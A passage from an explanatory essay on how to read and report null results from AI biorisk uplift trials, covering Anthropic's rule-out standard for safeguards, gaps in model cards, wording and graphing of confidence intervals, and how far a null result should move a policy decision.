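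Anthropic explained its decision in terms of the rule-out standard. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company must use stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, was acting as a precaution, and might withdraw the safeguards if the model turned out not to need them.

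That explanation is easy to misunderstand. Billy Perrigo's report for *Time*, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, accurately said at the start that such models "might be capable" of helping terrorists, but a reader who saw only the headline could think the model had crossed a danger threshold. "We could not rule it out" means that evidence is missing, yet a listener can mistake it for a finding of danger as easily as they can mistake "no significant difference" for a finding of safety.

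One argument for the rule-out standard is that it gives companies a reason to run better studies, because a weak study leaves a company with safeguards it may not need. The prove-harm standard, like an ordinary significance test, favors a company that tests very few people. The rule-out standard also keeps safeguards in place during testing. Anthropic says that assessing a model takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and under the prove-harm standard people could use the model without extra protection in the meantime. The company can also remove safeguards later if they prove unnecessary, but it cannot undo an attack that happened without them.

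The case for the prove-harm standard is that safeguards mostly burden people doing legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked about 85% fewer biology requests on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, after a change meant to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic could remove that many blocks within about two months, the original precaution was much broader than it later thought necessary. Supporters can also point out that every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, so a higher score did not mean a workable plan.

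For a hazard this severe, the rule-out standard seems the better default, as long as the company states which effect it is trying to rule out and reviews the safeguards as evidence arrives. How much the safeguards may reasonably cost is a separate calculation.

Anthropic has not applied the standard uniformly. The Opus 4.5 trial alone could not rule out a ratio above 2, but the company did not add ASL-4 safeguards, relying instead on other tests and its view that that cutoff was conservative. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before and restricted access to advanced biology anyway. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* was making the positive claim that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

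### Can a small study rule anything out?

The number of people a trial needs to rule out a risk depends on how far the true effect is from the line. Critics of the rule-out standard therefore go too far when they object that small studies can never rule anything out, so safeguards would be permanent whatever the truth. The table gives the approximate group size needed for an 80% chance that the 95% interval ends below 2.8. It assumes a control average of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the most reassuring version of the Opus 4 trial.

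| True ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 24 |
| 2.3 | 65 |
| 2.53 | 240 |

A trial with ten people per group can therefore clear a model that helps only a little, and the Mythos Preview trial ruled out an effect as large as its new line with 12 people. But a trial with ten per group will usually fail to clear a model near the line, which is when a company most needs an answer. The numbers in the table are for graded scores. Studies that only count successes and failures usually need more people, and a lower line would raise every number.

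Companies can also use evidence that requires no volunteers. Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, where failure shows that a model is below a threshold, from harder "rule-in" tests, where success shows that it has crossed one. Most of its tests in May 2025 were rule-out tests. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a dangerous task, it probably cannot guide anyone through it.

This works only while models still fail the tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of this kind quickly stopped being difficult for new models. A high score removes the easiest evidence that a model is safe without proving that it is dangerous, so the company has to rely more on small human trials and expert opinion. A summary of Anthropic's revised policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a "zone of ambiguity",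 in which models pass the available tests but the evidence of high risk is still too weak to persuade the public.

Accordingly, Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that it will put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can include evidence that a single threshold would miss, but it is harder for an outsider to check because it doesn't require any single result to come out a particular way.

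### What the reports leave out

Under the STREAM reporting standard, developers should explain what a chemical or biological test measures, how they ran it and how it affected their decision. They should also state which results would have overturned their conclusion. The standard focuses on automated tests, but the same explanations would suit uplift trials.

| Model | People with the model / without | Result reported | Line | What readers still need for an interval |
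|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 8–10 / 8–10 | Ratio 2.53 | 2.8 and 5 | Meaning of the ± figures, exact group sizes |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 / 11 (published later) | Ratio 1.97 | Above 2 | Spread of scores |
| Mythos Preview | 12 / 6 | 4.3 critical failures | Below 1.8 | Spread of failures (limits possible) |
| Mythos 5, chemistry | 7 / 3 | "Significant uplift" | None stated | All scores |

Some of the gaps affect more than the interval. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used a model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the protocols "significantly better" than the control group's but gives neither a p-value nor the control group's average. Some figures also change slightly between cards. Anthropic first reported an average of 5.8 critical failures for Opus 4.5 and later 5.6, with no explanation in the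 later trial's description.

Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results because they are sensitive, although it gives its full assessment to outside testing partners. A detailed scoring guide for a weapons task could help an attacker, but a group size, a standard deviation or the meaning of a ± sign probably would not. An official's adviser needs those details to work out what a trial has ruled out.

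## Writing and showing the result

An adviser has to explain a study's result to someone who may read only three lines. A good short account starts with the question the researchers asked, then gives the best estimate as a number of people and the range of effects that still fit the data. It then states what the study rules out and what it leaves open, and ends with the test conditions (which model, which users and when).

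Suppose researchers recruit 100 biology students with no laboratory training and give them a harmless laboratory exercise. They randomly assign 50 to use a chatbot and the internet, and the other 50 to use only the internet. Twelve students in the chatbot group succeed, compared with eight in the other group. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 points worse to 23 points better (Newcombe's method) and a p-value of 0.45. The responsible official had said beforehand that a gain of at least 10 points would justify new safeguards. The interval includes gains both above and below that threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

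Experiments support some parts of the recommended order, and the rest is based on judgment. Most of the experiments used students, health professionals or paid online participants, so the findings may not apply to ministers or company executives.

### Size and certainty

One template for reporting results comes from GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In *GRADE guidelines 26*, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020) advise reviewers to express both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence in each sentence. The verb gives the size, as in "reduces", "reduces slightly" or "results in little to no difference". Reviewers add "probably" or "likely" if certainty is moderate, "may" if it is low, and no qualifier if it is high. If certainty is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain.

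This is an improvement on "no significant difference", which mixes size and certainty. But the template is based on what experts found acceptable, not on tests of what readers understood. Santesso and colleagues held workshops and surveyed 110 people, of whom 72% described themselves as specialists in review or guideline methods and 13% as readers of reviews. About 20% found "little to no difference" unacceptable, and 35% to 40% objected to "does not reduce". The template still allows "the evidence suggests" for low-certainty evidence, although 57% of respondents had rejected "suggests". Some also pointed out that readers could take "may" to mean "may or may not".

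The template has a more serious problem with null results, because it takes the size of the effect from the estimate and ignores the interval. In one of Santesso and colleagues' examples, a treatment raises quality of life by 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, when a gain of 1 point would matter. The interval runs from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 2.3. They would write that the treatment "may have little to no effect on quality of life", but the data also fit a gain of more than twice the 1 point that would matter. That sentence will probably mildly reassure readers, though an inconclusive result should not reassure them.

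The template lets one student out of 100 change the message too much. In the chatbot study, the estimate of 8 points is below the official's threshold of 10, so the template gives "the chatbot may make little to no difference". If one more student with the chatbot had succeeded, the estimate would have been 10 points and the sentence would have been "the chatbot may increase success".

Santesso and colleagues base this rule on the fact that a confidence interval accounts only for chance, while a GRADE rating also considers bias and whether the evidence applies to the people in question. They therefore include the interval's width in the rating. That makes sense for a review of many trials, but an official who has to compare the effect with a threshold needs to see the interval's upper end. Santesso and colleagues also allow reviewers to report the estimate, the interval and the certainty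 rating separately, which is better for null results.

They also recommend judging an effect's size in absolute terms. A risk ratio of 0.84 means three fewer hip fractures per 1,000 people if 20 in 1,000 would otherwise have one, but 32 fewer if 200 in 1,000 would. GRADE guidance in the *BMJ* (2025) recommends tables that show both relative and absolute effects. Uplift studies need both too, because the wet-lab trial ruled out a large gain in percentage points but not a doubling.

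### What people take from a summary

Uncertain findings are hard to convey even to people with some training. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues (2016) gave 813 midwifery students summaries of two Cochrane reviews, one with a clear finding and one with an uncertain one. The students chose which of six statements best described each result. About 62% chose the same statement as a panel of experienced reviewers for the clear finding, but only 41% did for the uncertain one.

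The researchers randomly assigned students to read a scientific abstract or a plain-language summary, and showed the authors' conclusions to a random half of each group. For the uncertain finding, 39.3% of students with plain-language summaries answered correctly, compared with 42.7% of those with abstracts. The interval for the difference runs from 10.1 points worse with plain language to 3.4 points better, so simpler wording alone did not help much, if at all.

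Including the conclusions raised the share of students who interpreted the uncertain finding correctly from 37.3% to 44.7%, a gain of 7.3 points (interval 0.6 to 14.1). Students given a plain-language summary without conclusions did worst, at 32.5%. These results are the best reason to state what a study rules out and what it leaves open instead of expecting the official to infer it from the numbers. Even so, more than half of the students who saw the conclusions chose the wrong statement.

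There is less evidence from officials. In *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) found six randomized trials whose participants included legislators, public health managers and members of guideline panels. Summaries made little to no difference to participants' knowledge, understanding or beliefs, or to whether they used the evidence in decisions. But participants found tables of results slightly easier to understand than full reviews, and preferred tables that gave event rates and absolute differences.

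Tables seem to help people find a number. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* describes a small trial in which participants received a review with or without a table of its main findings. With the table, 93% correctly answered a question about the risk in the comparison group, compared with 44% without it. For the treated group, the figures were 87% and 11%. Two other trials the paper covers found no significant difference in understanding between formats. *Plain language summaries* reports that readers of a more structured Cochrane summary, with results in numbers as well as words, did better on knowledge tests than readers of the format Cochrane then recommended.

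The briefing should give the counts early and explain them, because an official can correctly repeat "12 against eight" and still think the chatbot works.

### Does giving a range help?

Showing a confidence interval makes people less likely to read a null result as "no effect". Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In research on Australian university students, 39% interpreted non-significant results as "no effect" when shown a significance test, compared with 13% when shown a confidence interval.

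In another study, researchers interpreted two results of similar size, one significant and the other not. Among those who saw intervals, 94.7% of those who reasoned without referring to significance correctly called the results similar, compared with 40.0% of those who referred to it. Participants chose how to reason, so those who answered correctly may simply have been better statisticians. Still, this is a reason to put the p-value in a technical note rather than in the main text of a briefing.

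People also misunderstand confidence intervals. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants judged six statements, all false by the strict definition. One was that the true average had a 95% chance of being inside the interval. Both groups accepted more than three statements on average. According to Lytsy and colleagues, only about 2% of participants rejected all six.

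García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that this result may be an artifact of a questionnaire that listed only misinterpretations, and that accepting some of the statements does not prove misunderstanding. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, reject a similar defense by other critics, saying the data give no sign that participants had a correct meaning in mind.

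This dispute matters less in a briefing than in a statistics course. An official who thinks there is a 95% chance that the effect lies between 8 fewer successes per 100 and 23 more has the definition wrong but understands that the answer is very uncertain. An official who hears "no effect" understands the result much less well. The definition matters more when there is strong earlier evidence, because the probability of the effect lying in that range should then take that evidence into account. A writer can avoid the problem by saying that the results "fit anything from 8 fewer to 23 more" and putting "95% confidence interval" in the technical note.

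### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers may leave out the range because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this fear is justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

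Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.24), while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. In the first experiment alone, the range's effect on trust in the number was not significant. Anyone who took that null result to mean that ranges do not reduce trust would have missed the small effect in the pooled data.

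The researchers also worked with BBC News on a live article about unemployment. Some readers saw that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and others saw only 3.9%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those shown the range saw the figure as less certain, but the two groups' trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not differ significantly.

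Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Trust in its source fell by 0.06 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. This null result is precise enough to rule out a drop large enough to matter, at least for people like these. Describing the uncertainty in vague words lowered trust more, and neither form ever increased it.

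People react differently to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that 25–49% of participants across several studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval on a graph confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information.

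The same experiments show that readers may accept a range without noticing how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, it made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, of 2,309 people in the UK, those who saw a range rated the number no less certain than those who saw none did. This resembles the variance neglect that Vivalt and Coville found at development workshops. Just adding "(−8 to 23)" to a briefing may therefore do little to convey the uncertainty, so the writer should explain that the range includes both no effect and effects that would call for action.

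Subtler wording had even less effect. In the online experiments, putting "estimated" or "around" before a number did not make people think it was less certain.

Most of these participants were members of the public reading about statistics they had no responsibility for. An official about to sign an order has more reason to care how wide a range is, but may also be less patient with an adviser who sounds unsure. The results make it hard to justify leaving out the range for fear of losing trust, but they do not show how officials react.

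### Graphs

Journalists often leave uncertainty off charts. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) lists several reasons, including fears that showing it will confuse readers or make the data look questionable, and a belief that simpler charts make decisions easier. The trust experiments suggest that the worry about credibility is exaggerated, but confusion is a real risk.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports an experiment in which paid online participants played a game that they won by sliding a boulder farther than an opponent. Players could rent a special boulder that went slightly farther on average and gave them a 57% chance of winning. One group saw each boulder's average distance with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average. Another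 saw 95% prediction intervals, which show how much individual slides vary.

People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals said 67%. The first group was also willing to pay 80 units of game money for it, compared with 50 in the second group. It was worth 17.5 to someone maximizing expected winnings. Confidence intervals around averages can be very narrow in a large study, and when the graph's axis covers only that narrow range, a small difference looks very large. Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the gap between the groups but did not close it.

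In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues kept the confidence intervals but extended the axis to cover the range of individual slides, which helped somewhat. Prediction intervals worked better, as did animations that showed one random slide from each boulder at a time. According to the blog post *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that experts make the same mistake in three more randomized experiments, described in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. Participants included data scientists, faculty and medical professionals.

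An uplift briefing may not need prediction intervals, though the lesson about the axis still applies. Hofman and colleagues say their measures suit people making decisions for themselves, while policymakers may care more about the average over a large group, for which a confidence interval is the right choice. When each person either succeeds or fails, the counts also show how much outcomes vary. For example, 38 of the 50 students with the chatbot failed.

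Readers can also misinterpret graphs that give each group its own error bar. Suppose two groups average 50 and 56 marks, each with an interval of plus or minus 4. The bars run from 46 to 54 and from 52 to 60, so they overlap, and many readers would conclude that the difference is not significant. But the interval for the difference is 6 ± √(4² + 4²), or about 0.3 to 11.7, which excludes zero. Graphing the difference with its interval avoids this problem.

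For the chatbot study, the graph could be a single horizontal line from 8 fewer successes per 100 people to 23 more, with a small mark at the estimate of 8 more. Vertical lines at 0 and 10, labelled "no effect" and "the department would act", would let the reader see that the interval crosses both. The mark should be small because adding averages to displays of uncertainty can bias readers. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) found that it slightly biased online participants' judgments and decisions. The design follows from comparing an interval with a threshold, and its advantage for officials is a conjecture.

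### Disputed phrases

Writers disagree about several phrases used to report null results. Most of their claims about how readers interpret these phrases are conjecture, including many of those in the table below.

| Phrase | What a reader may conclude | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|
| "Compatible with no effect" | There is no effect | Conjecture, though many people read null results this way |
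| "Inconclusive" | The study taught us nothing | Conjecture |
| "A positive trend" | The effect is real and more data will confirm it | Santesso and colleagues call a similar phrase confusing but did not test it |
| "Failed to find an effect" | The effect exists and the researchers missed it, or the study went wrong | Conjecture |
| "At most a mild uplift" | The study ruled out anything more than mild | Conjecture, plus an article that turned OpenAI's phrase into "negligible additional risk" |
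| "No evidence of uplift" | There is evidence of no uplift | The WHO had to clarify a similar statement, and Santesso and colleagues call "no evidence to support" confusing |

"Compatible with" is close to what an interval means, and some statisticians want to rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana treat a statement that the data are "compatible with" a range as correct, but Lytsy and colleagues report that others dispute this. For a briefing, the bigger danger is quoting only one end of the interval. The chatbot study's risk ratio is 1.5, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.4, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a tripling of the success rate. A company could truthfully report only the first possibility and a campaigner only the second, so the writer should give both ends or neither.

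Calling the chatbot study "inconclusive" is accurate, but "inconclusive about a gain of 10 successes per 100" is much more informative. The study does provide evidence against a gain of 30 per 100, which would be useful to an official who had feared a gain that large.

"A positive trend" is hard to defend. The researchers made a single comparison, so there was no trend over time, and if a tool does nothing, almost half of studies will still favor it by chance. "The chatbot group did slightly better, which could be luck" gives the same information without implying that the result is heading toward significance. "Failed to find" has a similar problem. "Did not find" is more neutral, but the range should still be reported with it.

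For the chatbot study, an accurate "at most" statement would be "at most about 23 extra successes per 100 people", which is too large to call mild when the threshold is 10. It is best to avoid the phrase "no evidence" altogether and say either that nobody has studied the question or what studies found.

Respondents to the GRADE survey thought readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain" and preferred "the evidence is uncertain". Naming what is uncertain is clearer still, as in "the study does not show whether the chatbot adds 10 successes per 100".

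### The chatbot result in four lengths

The table shows three short forms of the chatbot result, each with a false reassurance and a false alarm.

| | Sound | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Study too small to show whether chatbot helps novices in the lab | Chatbot gives novices no edge in the lab, study finds | Chatbot boosts novices' lab success by 50% |
| Two-sentence briefing | Twelve of 50 novices with the chatbot completed a laboratory exercise, compared with eight of 50 with only the internet. The results fit anything from 8 fewer successes per 100 people to 23 more, so they do not show whether the chatbot adds the 10 per 100 at which the department would act. | A randomized trial found no significant difference between novices with and without the chatbot. Current chatbots therefore do not increase the risk. | Novices with the chatbot were 50% more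 likely to succeed. The true increase could be more than threefold, so the department should treat the chatbot as dangerous. |
| Answer to "So is it safe?" | "We don't know yet. The people with the chatbot did slightly better, but that could be luck. A huge effect looks unlikely, but the study was too small to tell you whether there's one you would act on." | "Yes. They tested it properly and found nothing." | "No. It made people half as likely again to succeed." |

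The false versions contain true statements: the difference was not significant, and 12 is 50% more than eight. The false reassurance leaves out the range and applies the result to all current chatbots, although the researchers tested only one. The false alarm gives the relative increase without the counts and presents the estimate and the upper limit as established facts.

A half-page note has room for all six parts in the recommended order.

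> Researchers tested whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 100 biology students with no laboratory training five days to complete a harmless exercise. They chose 50 at random to use the chatbot as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Twelve of the 50 students with the chatbot succeeded, compared with eight of the 50 without it. That is a difference of 8 successes per 100 people, which could easily be luck. The results fit anything from 8 fewer successes per 100 people with the chatbot to 23 more. They count against a very large benefit, such as 30 extra successes per 100, but do not show whether the chatbot adds 10 per 100, the level at which the department said it would act. The researchers tested the March 2026 version with its safety filters off. The result may not hold for later versions, people with laboratory experience or longer projects.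 If the chatbot has no effect, a study of about 420 people would have a four in five chance of ruling out a gain of 10 per 100. In technical terms, the difference was 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 23, p = 0.45).

Small edits could make this note misleading. If the writer cut the third paragraph, the official would see only that the gap "could easily be luck" and might stop worrying. If the writer kept "23 more" but cut "8 fewer", the note would alarm the official. The last two paragraphs are the easiest to cut for length, but the sentence about later versions should stay because officials may read the note after the developer has replaced the model.

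The spoken question is the hardest to answer because "safe" covers much more than the researchers tested. A minister who asks whether something is safe may be thinking of every user and every future version, but the study measured one exercise with one group of students. An adviser with only ten seconds should still begin with "we don't know yet", since the minister may remember only the first few words.

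### When the result does exclude an important effect

Now suppose the researchers test 1,000 people in each group, and 160 succeed with the chatbot compared with 150 without it. The result is still null, with a p-value above 0.5, but the interval runs from about 2 fewer successes per 100 people to 4 more. The whole interval is below the official's threshold of 10, so the briefing should be more definite.

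A sound headline would be "Chatbot adds little or nothing to novices' success at lab exercise". The briefing could say, "Of 1,000 novices with the chatbot, 160 completed the exercise, compared with 150 of 1,000 without it. The results rule out a gain of more than about 4 per 100, well below the department's threshold for action of 10 per 100." The answer to "So is it safe?" could be, "This version doesn't help beginners enough on this exercise for you to act. I can't promise that for the next version or for people with more training."

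"Chatbot poses no biological risk" would be falsely reassuring, because the researchers tested only one exercise. A cautious adviser could easily write "Scientists still can't say whether chatbot helps", which would be a false alarm. A very small gain remains possible, but the study answered the official's question about a gain of 10 per 100 for these users and this version.

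## How far a null result should move a decision

An official who has read a clear summary of a null result still has to decide how much less worried to be. That depends on what the official believed beforehand and how likely the study was to detect the effect. Whether to act then depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

### What "not significant" is worth by itself

Imagine that researchers test 200 software tools, half of which do nothing and half of which double people's success rate. Each study uses the usual 5% threshold and has 36% power to detect a doubling. Of the 100 useless tools, 95 produce a null result and five produce a false alarm. Of the 100 useful tools, 64 also produce a null result. That makes 159 null results, 95 of them from useless tools. Someone who hears only that one tool's result was "not significant" should therefore be about 60% confident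 that it does nothing, up from 50%.

As a formula, the reasoning is

posterior odds of no effect = prior odds × (1 − significance level) ÷ (1 − power)

The prior odds are the chance of no effect divided by the chance of the stated effect before the study, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. In the example, the two are equally likely beforehand, so the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or 1.48. Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds gives the probability of no effect, which is 1.48 ÷ 2.48, or about 60%.

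The power figures in the next table come from the wet-lab trial of 153 novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, but they calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (close to a doubling of the success rate when success is rare) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

| Power | Final confidence in "no effect", starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
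|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 73% | 47% | 78% | 93% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 97% |

A minister who began 80% sure that models double novices' odds of success should still be 73% sure after hearing "not significant". A skeptic who began 80% sure that models don't double the odds should become 86% sure, so the two still disagree almost as much as before.

The 90% row is easy to misuse because Hong and colleagues calculated that power before the trial, when they expected 18.8% of novices to succeed without models. The rise they planned for amounts to an odds ratio of 2.9, but at the much lower success rate they saw, the power to detect that ratio was about 73%. With the lower power that Fisher's exact test gives, a reader who starts at 50% ends at about 55% for an odds ratio of 2 and 70% for an odds ratio of 3.

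### What the full result adds

The formula compares "no effect" with only one stated effect. A tool that raised success by a tenth would almost always produce a null result in a trial this size, so the null result is very weak evidence against an effect that small. Being "90% confident of no effect" only means being 90% confident that the effect is zero rather than one particular large effect.

Reporting only "not significant" also discards most of the data. In the novice trial, four people with models succeeded, compared with five without, but 12 against five would also have been a null result. The actual counts fit "no effect" about 2.5 times as well as they fit a doubling. A reader who gave "no effect" a 50% chance against a doubling would therefore move to about 71%, rather than the 60% given by the formula.

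Sometimes the full data support the opposite conclusion from the formula. In the invented study with six successes against three, the power to detect a doubling was only 12%, so the formula raises a reader's confidence that the tool does nothing from 50% to 52%. But the counts fit a doubling about twice as well as no effect, so a reader who sees them should be only about 34% confident that the tool does nothing. Readers should therefore use the estimate and its interval if they have them, and the formula only if all they have is a newspaper line and a power figure.

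Different methods can also give a minister numbers about the same trial that seem to contradict each other. Hong and colleagues' Bayesian analysis gives a 78% probability that models raise a novice's chance of completing all three core tasks. The formula, with even prior odds and 73% power, gives a 78% probability that models have no effect.

The probabilities from the formula and the Bayesian model refer to different effects. The formula allows only two possibilities, no effect or a tripling of the odds. The Bayesian model counts any benefit, however small, gives no weight to an effect of exactly zero, and uses evidence from other tasks. If the models being studied help slightly, the true effect is closer to zero than to a tripling, but the Bayesian model still counts it as a benefit. An adviser who quotes a probability should always say which effect it refers to.

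### What informed readers did with the novice trial

Before the novice trial's results came out, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without models and 5.2% with them.

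Virologists gave the highest median forecasts of success, 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the lowest, 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the group comparisons they tested, so these forecasts do not establish that forecasting skill beats expertise.

They also asked how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that "most forecasters" revised their estimates down slightly, but only 40% of those who answered again did so.

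A fall of a third is a substantial response, even to such a surprising result, because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists, and the trial tested none of these. Suppose a forecaster thought that novices with language models accounted for a third of the 0.3%. Removing that risk entirely would bring the total down to 0.2%. A 2025 trial can't justify removing it entirely, because the question was about 2028, when people will have better models.

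The forecasters' answers to another question provide a second check. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median forecast of outbreak risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%, or about 2.3 times as high. The forecasters had expected a 27% success rate with models in the actual trial, then learned it was 5%. Applying the same ratio in reverse would have lowered the median from 0.3% to about 0.13%. But a trial of 2026 models is better evidence about 2028 than a trial of 2025 models, so a smaller change was reasonable.

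The median forecast moved by a sensible amount by either check. This shift is weaker evidence about how well people update, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions before answering again. Parry and colleagues had no comparison group that saw only the predictions, so nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the trial.

The forecasters may have reacted too strongly when predicting future trials. After learning the results, they expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, but that narrow range reflects how much they agreed rather than how precisely the true rate was known. Four successes in 77 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 13% for the 2025 models alone. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models give better advice, which is a reason to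 expect a larger improvement than the forecasters did.

High scores by models on tests seem to move experts' risk estimates more than disappointing laboratory results do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. An expert who had raised an estimate fivefold largely because of test scores should probably have lowered it by more than a third after the novice trial. But Parry and colleagues' respondents started at 0.3%, so they may have had a smaller increase to reverse.

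### What each mistake would cost

A change in belief matters to an official only if it changes what to do. In the invented chatbot study, 12 of 50 students succeeded with the chatbot and 8 of 50 without it. Suppose safeguards would cost $4 million a year, mostly in blocked research. If the chatbot adds 10 successes per 100 people and the department does nothing, the expected damage is $50 million a year. For simplicity, assume that the chatbot adds either 10 successes per 100 people or none, and that the safeguards prevent all the damage.

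Safeguards are then the cheaper choice whenever the chance of the harmful effect is above 8% ($4 million ÷ $50 million). Suppose the department's advisers put the chance at 30% before any study.

| Evidence | Chance that the chatbot adds 10 per 100 | Expected yearly cost without safeguards | Yearly cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 30% | $15 million | $4 million |
| Null result from 100 people (12 against 8) | 41% | $20 million | $4 million |
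| Null result from 2,000 people (160 against 150) | Close to 0% | Close to $0 | $4 million |

Although its result was null, the small study slightly strengthens the case for safeguards, because the observed gain of 8 per 100 is closer to 10 than to zero. The large study removes that case, though a careful adviser would still have some doubt, because the researchers may have set the wrong task or tested the wrong people. If that doubt leaves a 3% chance of the harmful effect, the expected damage is $1.5 million, and the department should still leave the chatbot unchanged.

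If the damage were $500 million instead, the break-even point would fall to 0.8%, and the remaining 3% doubt would be enough to justify safeguards despite an excellent null result. OpenAI made this point in its account of the GPT-4 study, arguing that false negatives (missed dangers) could be much worse than false positives (false alarms) in safety testing. It wanted such a study to serve as a "tripwire", which is not much use if it often misses real dangers.

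Researchers can miss fewer dangers without recruiting more participants if they accept more false alarms. In a trial the size of the novice trial, loosening the one-sided threshold from 5% to 20% would raise the power to detect a doubling from somewhat under 40% to about 70%. A null result would then be more reassuring, because the trial would have been more likely to detect a real effect. However, one useless model in five would set off a false alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a larger study, but less so if it leads straight to a ban.

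The same arithmetic also shows a weakness of extreme caution. If the imagined damage is large enough, the break-even probability becomes so small that no study could show the real probability to be lower. "We cannot rule it out" is true of nearly everything, because every study leaves a range of possible effects and some doubt about its methods. Both groups in the novice trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so an official who restricts whatever might help an attacker would have no obvious reason to exempt it.

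Precaution also does harm. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the novice trial, counts a model's refusal to answer legitimate scientific questions as a false positive, and expects the harm from such refusals to grow as models become more useful to scientists. If a refusal delays work on a vaccine, the result may include deaths as well as financial losses, and the official should count these along with the blocked research as harms of precaution.

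Higher stakes justify acting on weaker evidence, but an official still needs an estimate of how likely the harm is. These estimates can differ widely. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' first-round outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For many decisions, that disagreement will matter more than whether a trial of 153 people moved the median by a third. An adviser can help by working out the break-even probability and asking the official whether they think the harm is more or less likely than that, instead of debating whether it is possible.

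### Waiting for a better study

If the department waits for more evidence, it still has to decide whether to have safeguards in the meantime. In the invented example, waiting a year costs $4 million with safeguards and has an expected cost of about $20 million without them. The official can commission a better study and keep the safeguards in place until the results are in.

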